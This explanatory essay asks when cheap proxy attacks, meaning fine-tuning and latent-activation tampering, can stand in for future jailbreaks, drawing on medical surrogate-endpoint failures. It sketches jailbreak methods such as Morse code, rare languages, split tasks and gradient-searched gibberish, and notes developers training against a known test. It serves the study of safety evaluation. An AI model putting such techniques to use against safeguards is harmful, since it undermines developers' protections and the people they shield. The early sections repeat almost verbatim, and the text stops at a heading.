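# When a cheap elicitation attack can stand in for jailbreaks nobody has seen yet

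## Jailbreaks, stand-in attacks and surrogate endpoints

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that make a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Before a model's release, the developer or an outside evaluator usually tries the jailbreaks already in circulation and counts how many still work, but later attackers will use new ones. Some evaluators therefore run a *proxy attack*, which is available now and takes little effort to run, and use its success rate as a stand-in for that of the *target attacks*, jailbreaks nobody has devised yet. The proxy attack may involve training the model for a few extra steps or disturbing its internal signals while it runs.

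Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. Drug trials often measure blood pressure because strokes and deaths take too long to count, and biostatisticians have developed criteria for when to trust such a substitute. Evaluators of AI models have no established standard like this, but they can borrow the medical criteria if they check that each one still makes sense for attacks on software.

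### Refusals and ways around them

A language model first learns by predicting text from an enormous collection that includes dangerous material. Developers then *fine-tune* it by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey guided by over 100 experts, gives the main method as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that rate well. *Refusal training* uses such methods to teach the model to decline harmful requests. In *adversarial training*, developers also build their own attacks and train the model to refuse harmful requests that use them.

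*Defences* are changes intended to make a model refuse harmful requests or lack the capability to fulfil them. One defence, refusal training, leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025) describes models that behave well in most ordinary use but still have capabilities that an unforeseen attack, or a change to the model's internals, can bring back. Another defence, *unlearning*, is meant to erase specific knowledge, such as how to make pathogens more dangerous, while sparing the rest. Some unlearning methods adjust all of the model's parameters to raise its error on harmful data, and others first locate the parameters that seem to matter and change only those. *JPU* (2026), which proposes its own method, reports that models keep active jailbreak routes even after unlearning.

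Many jailbreaks are simple. An attacker can write the request in Morse code, translate it into a language that was scarce in the training data, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions across several conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many leading models now resist most of these tricks, but that new ones keep appearing. Other jailbreaks come from a computer search for a string of characters, often gibberish, that makes the model comply. All of these are *input-space attacks*, because they change only the text given to the model. *Elicitation* is the wider term for any method of drawing out a capability or behaviour that a model has but does not normally show. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, values good elicitation because it keeps evaluators from underestimating a model, but acknowledges that the methods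 are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models.

The usual yardstick is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a keyword search or another language model. The definition looks harmless, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how far the number can move while the model stays the same. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on each try, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per try becomes 98% after 392 tries. The team took 160 prompts from an earlier evaluation by Chu and colleagues and sent them, with no jailbreak at all, to the chat model Llama 2 7B. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of 31% for one answer per prompt. With 50 answers per prompt, at a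 setting that makes the answers more random, and with a success on any of the 50 counting as a success, the rate came to 83%. (The two teams' judges were not identical.)

Errors by the judge also affect the reported success rate. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the probability that the judge recognises a real success, and *f* the probability that it counts a failure as a success. The expected reported rate is then *t*α + *f*(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models with the same true rate, 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. The same problem affects comparisons of a model before and after a defence, since the defence may change the style of the answers and so the judge's errors.

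### Why known prompts give only a lower bound

The worst behaviour an evaluator finds by trying a set of inputs is a lower bound on the model's true worst case, because some untried input may produce worse. Eliciting a behaviour proves that the model can do "at least this much", as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) puts it, but failing to elicit it proves very little about what other inputs would produce.

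## Jailbreaks, stand-in attacks and surrogate endpoints

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Before a model's release, the developer or an outside evaluator usually tries known jailbreaks and counts how many still work, but people who attack the model later will use new ones. Some evaluators therefore run a *proxy attack*, which is available now and takes few resources, and use its success rate as a stand-in for the success rate of *target attacks*, the jailbreaks nobody has devised yet. The proxy may involve training the model for a few extra steps or disturbing its internal signals while it runs.

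Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. Drug trials often measure blood pressure instead of strokes and deaths, which take too long to count, and biostatisticians have worked out criteria for when such a substitute can be trusted. Evaluators of AI models have no such established standard, but they can borrow the medical criteria if they check that each one still makes sense for attacks on software.

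### Refusals and ways around them

A language model first learns by predicting text from an enormous collection that includes dangerous material. Developers then *fine-tune* it by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey guided by over 100 experts, describes the main method as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that rate well. *Refusal training* uses such methods to teach the model to decline harmful requests. In *adversarial training*, developers also build their own attacks and train the model to refuse harmful requests despite them.

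A *defence* is a change intended to make a model refuse harmful requests or lack the capability to fulfil them. Refusal training is one defence, but it leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025) described models that behave well in most ordinary use but still hold capabilities that an unforeseen attack, or a change to the model's internals, can bring back. *Unlearning* is a more ambitious defence, meant to erase specific knowledge, for instance about biological weapons, while sparing the rest. Some unlearning methods adjust all of the model's parameters to raise its error on harmful data, and others locate the parameters that seem to matter and change only those. According to *JPU* (2026), which proposes its own method, models keep active jailbreak routes even after the supposed erasure.

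Many jailbreaks are simple. An attacker can write the request in Morse code, translate it into a language that was rare in the training data, or split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions across several conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many leading models now resist most of these tricks, but that new ones keep appearing. Attackers find other jailbreaks by running a computer search for a string of characters, often gibberish, that makes the model comply. All of these are *input-space attacks*, because they change only the text that goes into the model.

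The wider term *elicitation* means any method of drawing out a capability or behaviour that a model has but does not normally show. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, values good elicitation because it keeps evaluators from underestimating a model. It also says current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models.

The usual yardstick is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a keyword search or another language model. The definition looks straightforward, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how far the number can move while the model stays the same. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on each try, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 −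 (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per try becomes 98% after 392 tries. The team took 160 prompts from an earlier evaluation by Chu and colleagues and sent them, with no jailbreak at all, to the chat model Llama 2 7B. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of 31% for one answer per prompt. With 50 answers per prompt, at a setting that makes answers more random, and with any success among the 50 enough to count, the rate came to 83%. (The two teams' judges were not identical.)

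Judge errors also affect the reported success rate. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the probability that the judge recognises a real success, and *f* the probability that it counts a failure as a success. The expected reported rate is then *t*α + *f*(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models with the same true rate, 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on the two models. Comparisons of a model before and after a defence have the same problem, since the defence may change the style of the answers and with it the judge's errors.

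### Why known prompts give only a lower bound

The worst behaviour an evaluator observes across a set of inputs is a lower bound on the model's worst behaviour, since an untried input may produce something worse but can't undo what was observed. A failed attack therefore proves very little, while a successful one conclusively shows that the system can do "at least this much", in the words of *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024).

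*Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) gives the example of an evaluator who asks a cooking assistant how to get french fries out of a deep fryer and how to get a cake out of an oven. The assistant recommends a utensil for the fries and gloves for the cake, which are both safe answers. When the evaluator adds that the kitchen has no utensils, the assistant suggests using fingers for the fries, so one of the two answers is unsafe. When the prompt also rules out gloves, both are unsafe. The measured risk has risen from 0 to 0.5 to 1 without any change to the assistant, and another clever prompt might draw an unsafe answer to a question that had looked safe throughout.

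Nobody can try every prompt. Models read text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different 20-token strings. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is far more than the number of particles in the known universe.

The gap between what testers find and what attackers find is large in practice too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in production. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about 50% when they had ten attempts. Adversarial training does not close the gap, because developers can train only against failures they already have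 specific examples of. Standard test sets also focus on known risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% covered only known risks defined in advance.

### Two cheap attacks on the model's internals

Che and colleagues took their remedy from safety engineering, where a building must withstand several times the load its designers expect. For a model, their equivalent of that extra load is the *tampering attack*, which changes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "tampering" differently, to mean secret interference with a system during its development.

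A *fine-tuning attack* briefly trains a model further to undo its safeguards. The attacker collects a small set of examples, such as harmful requests paired with compliant answers. A *forward pass*, one run of the computation from input to output, gives the probability that the model assigns to those answers. A *backward pass* then calculates which direction to adjust each weight to make the answers more probable. The attacker adjusts the weights and begins another round. Against models with refusal training, Che and colleagues needed 16 to 64 examples and 2 to 16 rounds. Some of their attacks altered all the weights, while others used a technique called LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They also tried fine-tuning on harmless text, such as Wikipedia articles, which can weaken a defence as a side effect.

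A *latent attack* changes the numbers a model computes internally, without changing its weights. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, which a series of layers then transforms. The attacker adds a disturbance δ to the embeddings or to the activations at some later layer, and uses forward and backward passes to adjust δ until harmful answers are as probable as possible on average over a set of training requests. A limit on its size, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, keeps δ from simply overwriting the model's computation. Because the attacker optimises over many requests together, a single δ can work on requests outside the training set. Ordinary users could not carry out this attack by typing a prompt, because the disturbed numbers generally don't correspond to any token.

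Che and colleagues counted the passes that each of their attacks took to develop:

| Attack | What it changes | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, a gradient-guided prompt search | Input text | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt, an older search of the same type | Input text | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompt | Input text | 1,920 | 0 |
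| BEAST, a search guided by how probable the text is | Input text | 630 | 0 |
| Embedding or latent attack | Activations | 600 | 600 |
| Fine-tuning attack | Weights | 1–16 | 1–16 |

Gradient-guided prompt search takes a lot of compute because text can only change a whole token at a time. The gradient suggests which token to swap, but the attacker has to run each candidate through the model to see whether the swap helps. For GCG, this works out to 512 forward passes per backward pass. An attacker can change weights and activations by tiny amounts in exactly the direction the gradient gives, without these trial runs.

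The counts are a rough guide to the computing required, because a pass over a batch of long examples takes more computing than a pass over one short prompt. The hyperparameter lists in the same paper also include fine-tuning runs of 25 and 50 steps, more than the 16 in the table, but even 50 steps would take about a hundredth of the forward passes in the shortest GCG search. The evidence that latent attacks need little computing is weaker. Their pass counts were well under those of the gradient-guided searches but higher than BEAST's.

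Tampering requires access to the model's weights or to a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Developers have that access and can grant it to evaluators. If the weights are public, attackers have it too, so a fine-tuning attack is a threat to measure in its own right. It is a proxy only when the question is about jailbreaks that arrive as input.

An evaluator might then make any of three claims about the proxy. A *ranking claim* is that the proxy orders defences correctly from weakest to strongest. A *predictive claim* is that it forecasts the target attacks' success rate, and a *bounding claim* is that it succeeds at least as often as they do. One claim can hold without the others. For example, an attack that succeeded every time on every model would satisfy the bounding claim but could not rank defences. The bounding claim is the relevant one for the lower-bound problem, since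 it would set an upper limit on the unknown success rate. Che and colleagues found considerable support for it across 65 models, all derived from one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Surrogate endpoints, and how far the comparison goes

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome that matters to patients, the *true endpoint*. *SurroPilot* (2026), a paper on software for assessing surrogates, explains that researchers use them when the true endpoint is rare, delayed or costly to observe. For example, to find out whether a new drug prevents strokes, researchers may have to follow thousands of patients for years, because most will not have a stroke in any given year. Blood pressure responds within weeks, so a trial can measure that instead. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) mentions two other surrogates: the level of cardiac enzymes in the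 blood, which stands in for damage to the heart muscle, and the count of CD4 immune cells in people with HIV.

Using a surrogate endpoint makes a trial shorter and cheaper. But *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) states that a treatment can improve the surrogate while harming the patient, and some approved drugs have done so.

To use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, researchers need to know that when a drug lowers blood pressure by some amount, strokes fall by a predictable amount. Knowing that people with high blood pressure have more strokes is not enough. Each trial gives only one pair of numbers, the drug's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true endpoint, so researchers need a collection of trials to see how closely the two effects move together. Biostatisticians call this the *trial-level association*.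 *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the idea to products built on language models. Each change to the product, such as a revised prompt or a new model, counts as one trial. The surrogate is the change's effect on an offline test, and the true endpoint is its effect on users in a live experiment.

The same translation works for proxy attacks:

| Clinical trial | Test of a proxy attack |
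|---|---|
| Patient | Harmful request |
| Treatment | Defence |
| One trial: treated group against control group | One comparison: defended model against the same model undefended |
| Surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure | Success rate of the proxy attack |
| True endpoint, such as stroke or death | Success rate of the target attacks |
| Collection of trials of different treatments | Collection of defences |

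An evaluator has an advantage over a doctor running a simple two-group trial, because the evaluator can put the same request to both the defended and the undefended model and compare the answers. In the trial, each patient receives either the drug or the control, so nobody sees what the other would have done.

The comparison has two weaknesses, and the more basic one is that the true endpoint cannot be measured before release, because it is the success rate of attacks that do not exist yet. Strokes are slow to arrive, but researchers can check a surrogate against past trials that measured both. Schultzberg can do much the same by running a live experiment. Evaluators of a defence can only estimate the true endpoint using *held-out attacks*, existing attacks that they keep out of the proxy's design and the defence's training. Che and colleagues used five input-space attacks this way, and added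 a stricter check with an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that co-authors outside the institute could not see. Held-out attacks are still not a random sample of future attacks, because they come from methods people have already thought of, and future attackers will choose their methods with today's defences in view.

The other weakness is that developers can tailor a model to the test. Once a release depends on a particular proxy attack, a developer has a reason to train against that attack and may leave the model as vulnerable as before to others, much as Volkswagen, in Gal's account, built cars that cut their emissions only under laboratory conditions. A developer who knows the proxy can also run it hundreds of times before the evaluator does and keep the version of the model that scores best. Drug companies have incentives too, but they cannot rehearse a trial on the patients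 who will enter it.

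## Medical surrogates that improved while patients did not

The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint involved drugs that steadied the heartbeat after a heart attack. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and the damaged heart tends to produce extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled with blood. Extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, chaotic electrical activity that soon kills unless someone shocks the heart. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) cites studies that linked between 25% and 50% of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular rhythms. Doctors reasoned that a drug that suppressed extra beats would save lives. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, did suppress them, and more than 250,000 Americans a year received one or the other after a heart attack, according to *Biomarkers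 and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012).

In Bennett Holman's history, which Leefmann retells and assumes to be correct, even a prominent supporter of the theory thought that only a minority of patients needed such drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies held a conference on whether trials could count extra beats instead of deaths. Speakers who favoured extra beats, the cheaper measure, dominated the conference. The FDA accepted their conclusion, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing extra beats did not guarantee a benefit.

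The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, finally counted deaths. By March 1989 its investigators had recruited 2,309 people who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on each patient. One of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75%), and only these patients entered the comparison with placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in every patient whose survival the investigators compared.

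The encainide and flecainide part of the trial was stopped after an average of ten months. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo, a death rate 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The relative increase was larger for the events the drugs were supposed to prevent. On the drugs, 33 patients died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarises the final analysis of 1,498 patients, in which 63 of 755 had died on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo, a ratio of about 2.4. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor who watched only for non-fatal problems would have had little warning.

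Nobody has established why the patients died. Both drugs slow the electrical impulse through the heart. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that in heart muscle short of blood, a slowed impulse can loop back and set off a new, dangerous rhythm. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) reports that investigators later got similar results with moricizine. Karakasis and colleagues also warn against generalizing the result too broadly, since about 78% of the patients had joined within 30 days of a heart attack and more than a third had received no treatment to restore the heart's blood supply. Flecainide may be safer in people with stable heart disease, though most of the evidence for that is observational.

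### Better cholesterol and denser bones

Torcetrapib blocks a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood, which raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and lowers LDL, the "bad" kind. Doctors already knew that statins lower LDL and prevent heart attacks, so a drug that improved both numbers looked promising.

In a trial called ILLUMINATE, investigators gave 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease the statin atorvastatin, and added torcetrapib for half of them. They had planned to follow the patients for an average of 4.5 years, but stopped after a median of 550 days because the torcetrapib group was doing worse. The figures come from the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010):

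| Measure | Torcetrapib and atorvastatin | Atorvastatin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Change in HDL at 12 months | +34.2 mg/dl | +0.5 mg/dl |
| Change in LDL at 12 months | −21.5 mg/dl | +0.9 mg/dl |
| Change in systolic blood pressure at 12 months | +5.4 mm Hg | +0.9 mm Hg |
| Patients with a major cardiovascular event | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Deaths from any cause | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 49 | 35 |
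| Other deaths | 40 | 20 |

Fleming and Powers suggest that the drug may have caused deaths by raising blood pressure through a hormone system unrelated to cholesterol. The investigators' later analysis doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Among patients whose systolic pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg, 0.9% died, compared with 1.5% of those whose pressure rose less or not at all. Blood pressure could still be a cause, because this comparison grouped patients by what happened after treatment began rather than at random. Deaths were also more common among patients with larger changes in potassium and bicarbonate, which suggests some effect outside the cholesterol system. But the investigators could not rule out that blocking the protein is itself harmful.

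An earlier trial, ILLUSTRATE, had provided a warning when it found that torcetrapib improved cholesterol as expected but did not slow the build-up of plaque in the arteries. Plaque is itself a surrogate, but it is more directly linked to heart attacks than cholesterol is.

Sodium fluoride increased bone density but did not reduce fractures. Women often lose bone after menopause, which makes their bones break more easily, and fluoride stimulates the body to form new bone. Researchers gave 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo, along with calcium, for four years. DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* reports that bone density rose by 35% in the spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. The women on fluoride nevertheless had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 among those on placebo, a difference that could be due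 to chance. Outside the spine, the fluoride group had 72 fractures and the placebo group had 24.

The researchers concluded that fluoride had made the skeleton more fragile. It added spongy bone, which makes up most of the spine, but density fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of hard outer bone. The new bone may also have been weaker than normal bone of the same density. Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues (2000), in *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis*, reviewed the trials and similarly found that fluoride could raise density in the lower spine without reducing fractures there, and that higher doses increased the risk of fractures elsewhere.

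### A drug that worked while its marker stood still

A surrogate can also lead researchers to reject a good treatment. In chronic granulomatous disease, a rare inherited disorder, white blood cells cannot make enough superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen that they need to kill bacteria. Patients suffer repeated severe infections. Ezekowitz, Orkin and Newburger had found in *Recombinant Interferon Gamma Augments Phagocyte Superoxide Production* that interferon gamma, an immune signalling protein, raised superoxide production in cells from patients with one variant of the disease. Superoxide production therefore seemed an obvious measure to use in a trial.

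*A controlled trial of interferon gamma to prevent infection* (1991) reports results for 128 patients who received injections of interferon or placebo three times a week for up to a year. The researchers considered using superoxide production and bacterial killing as their main endpoints, because many of the patients were children and a laboratory endpoint would have made the trial smaller and shorter, but they chose serious infections instead. Of the 63 patients on interferon, 14 had serious infections, compared with 30 of the 65 on placebo. Counting repeat infections, the totals were 20 and 56. Superoxide production did not change significantly, so if the researchers had relied on it, they would probably have abandoned a drug that prevented more than half of the infections.

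### Why a correlate can mislead

In 1996, the American biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described the causal patterns behind such errors. They explained that correlation with a clinical outcome is not enough to make a measure a valid surrogate for it.

Fleming and Powers illustrate the point with the Normal Hematocrit Trial, in which 1,233 patients with kidney failure took either a standard or a high dose of a drug that raises the haematocrit, the proportion of blood made up of red cells. At both doses, patients with a higher haematocrit died less often. When the investigators pooled the two groups, each extra 10 points of haematocrit was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. Yet the high dose, which raised the haematocrit, increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%. Biostatisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. Healthier patients may have reached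 higher readings at either dose, while the larger dose caused more blood clots.

The simplest reason a correlate fails as a surrogate is that it is not on the causal path to the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have few CD4 immune cells, but the underlying cause is the amount of virus in the mother's blood (the viral load), which affects both the CD4 count and the baby's risk. Fleming and Powers argue that a drug given late in pregnancy to raise the CD4 count would not change the baby's risk. Fluoride partly fits this pattern, because dense bone is usually strong but only the strength prevents fractures.

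A proxy attack could fail in a similar way. Suppose thorough refusal training makes models resistant to both fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, so the two success rates rise and fall together. If a developer then adds a defence that only makes the weights harder to retrain, the fine-tuning attack will succeed less often, but every jailbreak that worked before will still work.

In other cases the surrogate lies on only one of the disease's several causal paths. Fleming and Powers describe a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines. One produced stronger responses on two leading antibody measurements but cut cases by only 58%, while the other cut them by 85%. The better vaccine probably did better because of two additional ingredients, which provoked immune responses that neither measurement covered. Ranking the vaccines by those antibodies would have put them in the wrong order. The interferon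 trial shows the reverse problem, since the drug seems to have worked by a route that the superoxide test did not measure.

Even a surrogate on the causal path to the outcome can mislead if it is measured at the wrong time. Reteplase and alteplase both dissolve the clots that cause heart attacks. Reteplase restored full blood flow in more patients after 60 minutes (51% against 37%) and after 90 minutes (60% against 45%), so researchers expected it to save more lives. In a trial of 15,000 patients, 7.43% died within 30 days on reteplase and 7.22% on alteplase. Researchers then went back to the earlier data and saw that reteplase had been behind at 30 minutes (27% against 39%).

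Similarly, a model may have several routes to a harmful answer. A defence might block the internal changes that a latent attack exploits, yet do nothing to stop an attacker who splits a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions that the model has no reason to refuse. The surrogate could also miss a real improvement, as it did with interferon. If the defence is a separate filter on incoming text, it may stop many jailbreaks, but a fine-tuning attack tested on the model without the filter would show no improvement.

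Encainide, flecainide and torcetrapib illustrate the most dangerous pattern, in which the treatment has effects that bypass the surrogate. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats, but their other effects outweighed any benefit. Fleming and Powers object to the reasoning behind torcetrapib because such side effects differ from one class of drug to another. Cholesterol had proved a reasonable guide for statins, and researchers then trusted it for a drug that worked by a different mechanism and had different side effects.

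By analogy, a defence could open a new weakness while closing the one that a proxy attack tests. Extra safety training in English might weaken a model's refusals in a language that was rare in the training data, and a proxy attack run only in English would record an improvement. Likewise, a proxy that worked well for models with refusal training might give falsely reassuring results for unlearning, which changes the model in a different way.

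These patterns are more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for proving what went wrong in a particular case. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which deals with cancer trials, warns that even plausible biological explanations for a surrogate's failure often remain speculative. It also notes that surrogates usually track outcomes when researchers compare individual patients, but less often when they compare treatments. The same caution applies to any explanation of why a proxy attack gave misleading results about a defence.

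### What earned blood pressure its standing

Fleming and Powers think researchers rarely know enough to justify a surrogate by working out every path from the disease to the patient's death and everything the drug does along the way. They consider it more reliable to show, across many trials, that treatments' effects on the surrogate are strongly associated with their effects on survival.

Blood pressure passed this test. In June 2005 an FDA advisory committee looked at a graph that plotted large randomised trials by the difference in systolic blood pressure between their two groups and the odds ratio for major cardiovascular events. Larger reductions in pressure went with larger reductions in events, closely enough to predict one from the other. The analyses needed about 500,000 trial participants in total because researchers checked the relationship separately for five classes of drug,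 including diuretics, beta blockers and calcium channel blockers, in case one class had side effects that the others lacked.

Even so, blood pressure is not a good surrogate for every outcome. Its response to treatment predicted strokes very well, heart attacks and deaths less well, and heart failure poorly. By analogy, an evaluator should expect a proxy attack to predict some jailbreaks better than others. It might predict the success of computer-generated gibberish prompts but be nearly useless for jailbreaks that build gradually over a long conversation, so an evaluator would need to say which jailbreaks it stands in for.

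Tumour shrinkage has a weaker record. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, by DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, discusses 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer than other patients, but across the trials the correlation between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89. The drugs often have long-term effects that an early scan misses.

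Fleming and Powers grade endpoints on four levels, from direct measures of how patients feel, function or survive down to correlates. They place blood pressure on the second level, as a validated surrogate for several classes of drug. HIV viral load is on the third level because large and lasting reductions are "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit in some treatment settings, which can be enough for accelerated approval, a faster route to market. CD4 count, another measurement used in HIV research, is on the bottom level. DeMets describes a trial of two HIV drugs in 467 patients that helps to explain the low grade. After two months, the average change in CD4 count differed by 20 cells between the groups, which was statistically significant, but 157 patients in one group and 152 in the other went on to develop AIDS or die.

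Viral load has a stronger causal case than the CD4 count because the virus drives the disease. In this grading, it differs from blood pressure in the weight of trial evidence. Proxy attacks have far less evidence behind them than either. Che and colleagues tested them on relatives of a single model, which is a little like checking blood pressure in a single group of patients.

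## The criteria biostatisticians use, and the claim each one supports

Before running a proxy attack, an evaluator should decide which claim the result has to support, because each claim needs different evidence. Suppose an evaluator applies several defences, one at a time, to copies of the same model. Let *sᵢ* be the proxy attack's success rate against defence *i*, and *tᵢ* the success rate of the target attacks. The ranking claim is that *tᵢ* < *tⱼ* whenever *sᵢ* < *sⱼ*. The predictive claim is that *tᵢ* falls within a stated margin of *g*(*sᵢ*), where *g* is a rule the evaluator fixed in advance. The bounding claim is that *tᵢ* ≤ *sᵢ* for every defence.

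Some invented success rates for three defences show how far the claims can come apart:

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 | Claims that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy attack | 60% | 40% | 20% | |
| Target attacks, scenario 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% | Ranking and predictive |
| Target attacks, scenario 2 | 5% | 20% | 10% | Bounding |

In scenario 1, the proxy ranks the defences correctly, and the target success rate is always exactly 20 points higher than the proxy rate. A developer who treated the proxy rate as a ceiling would therefore be wrong every time. In scenario 2, the target rate never exceeds the proxy rate, but the defence that does worst against the proxy does best against jailbreaks.

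A developer choosing between two defences needs only the ranking claim, but one who has promised not to release a model above some level of risk needs a prediction or a bound. The evaluator also has to say whether *tᵢ* is the average success rate of the target attacks or the success rate of the strongest one. The average is easier to predict, but an attacker who knows several jailbreaks will use the one that works best.

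The medical criteria concern the *effect* of a treatment, which is the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients. These criteria suit the ranking claim, because subtracting the same undefended rate from every defence's result doesn't change their order, but they don't suit the bounding claim. If a defence cuts the proxy's success rate by 40 points and the jailbreaks' by 20, either rate could be higher afterwards.

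### How a defence can improve the proxy result and make jailbreaks easier

The surrogate paradox needs only two groups of requests. In this invented example, an evaluator puts 100 harmful requests to a model before and after its developer adds a defence:

| | Fine-tuning attack, before | Fine-tuning attack, after | Jailbreak, before | Jailbreak, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (70 requests) | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
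| Group B (30 requests) | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Success rate | 70% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

The defence looks like a clear improvement because the fine-tuning attack's success rate falls by 40 points, but the jailbreak goes from never working to working on 30% of requests.

The evaluator's assumptions were all true on average. The defence makes the model more resistant to fine-tuning, and the weakness that fine-tuning exploits helps the jailbreak. If the model had that weakness on every request, the jailbreak would work on the 30 requests in group B, and if it had the weakness on none, the jailbreak would never work. The defence has no separate effect on the jailbreak. Once a request's group is known, the fine-tuning result determines the jailbreak result, whether or not the model has the defence. Statisticians call a surrogate a *strong surrogate* when the treatment's whole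 effect passes through it.

The averages are misleading because they describe different requests. The defence removes the weakness in group A, where the jailbreak never worked, and adds it in group B, where the jailbreak depends on it. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox as a case where the treatment improves the surrogate on average and improving the surrogate helps the outcome on average, but the treatment still makes the average outcome worse.

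The idea of a strong surrogate needs some adjustment for attacks on software. Lower blood pressure can itself prevent a stroke, but fine-tuning one copy of a model cannot make a jailbreak succeed on another copy. Relying on a proxy attack therefore means assuming that both attacks exploit the same weakness and that the defence changes nothing else that affects the jailbreak.

### Why agreement across requests is not enough

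An evaluator who tested only the defended model in this example would find perfect agreement, because the jailbreak and fine-tuning work on the same 30 requests. The test correctly identifies the requests that are now vulnerable, but it doesn't show whether the defence made them vulnerable.

Within one model, the correlation between two attacks' success across requests largely reflects differences between the requests. Some requests are mild enough that almost any attack gets an answer, and others are so similar to the model's refusal training examples that most attacks fail. The two attacks will therefore tend to succeed on the same requests even if a defence affects them in completely different ways. Patients' general health may have had a similar effect in the Normal Hematocrit Trial.

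Medical agencies treat the two questions separately. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, quote guidance from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on which treatments the health service should fund. The institute considers patient-level association alone "not sufficient", particularly when the data come from one trial. The equivalent mistake for a proxy attack would be to test one model on thousands of requests and treat the result as evidence about defences.

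### Prentice's condition

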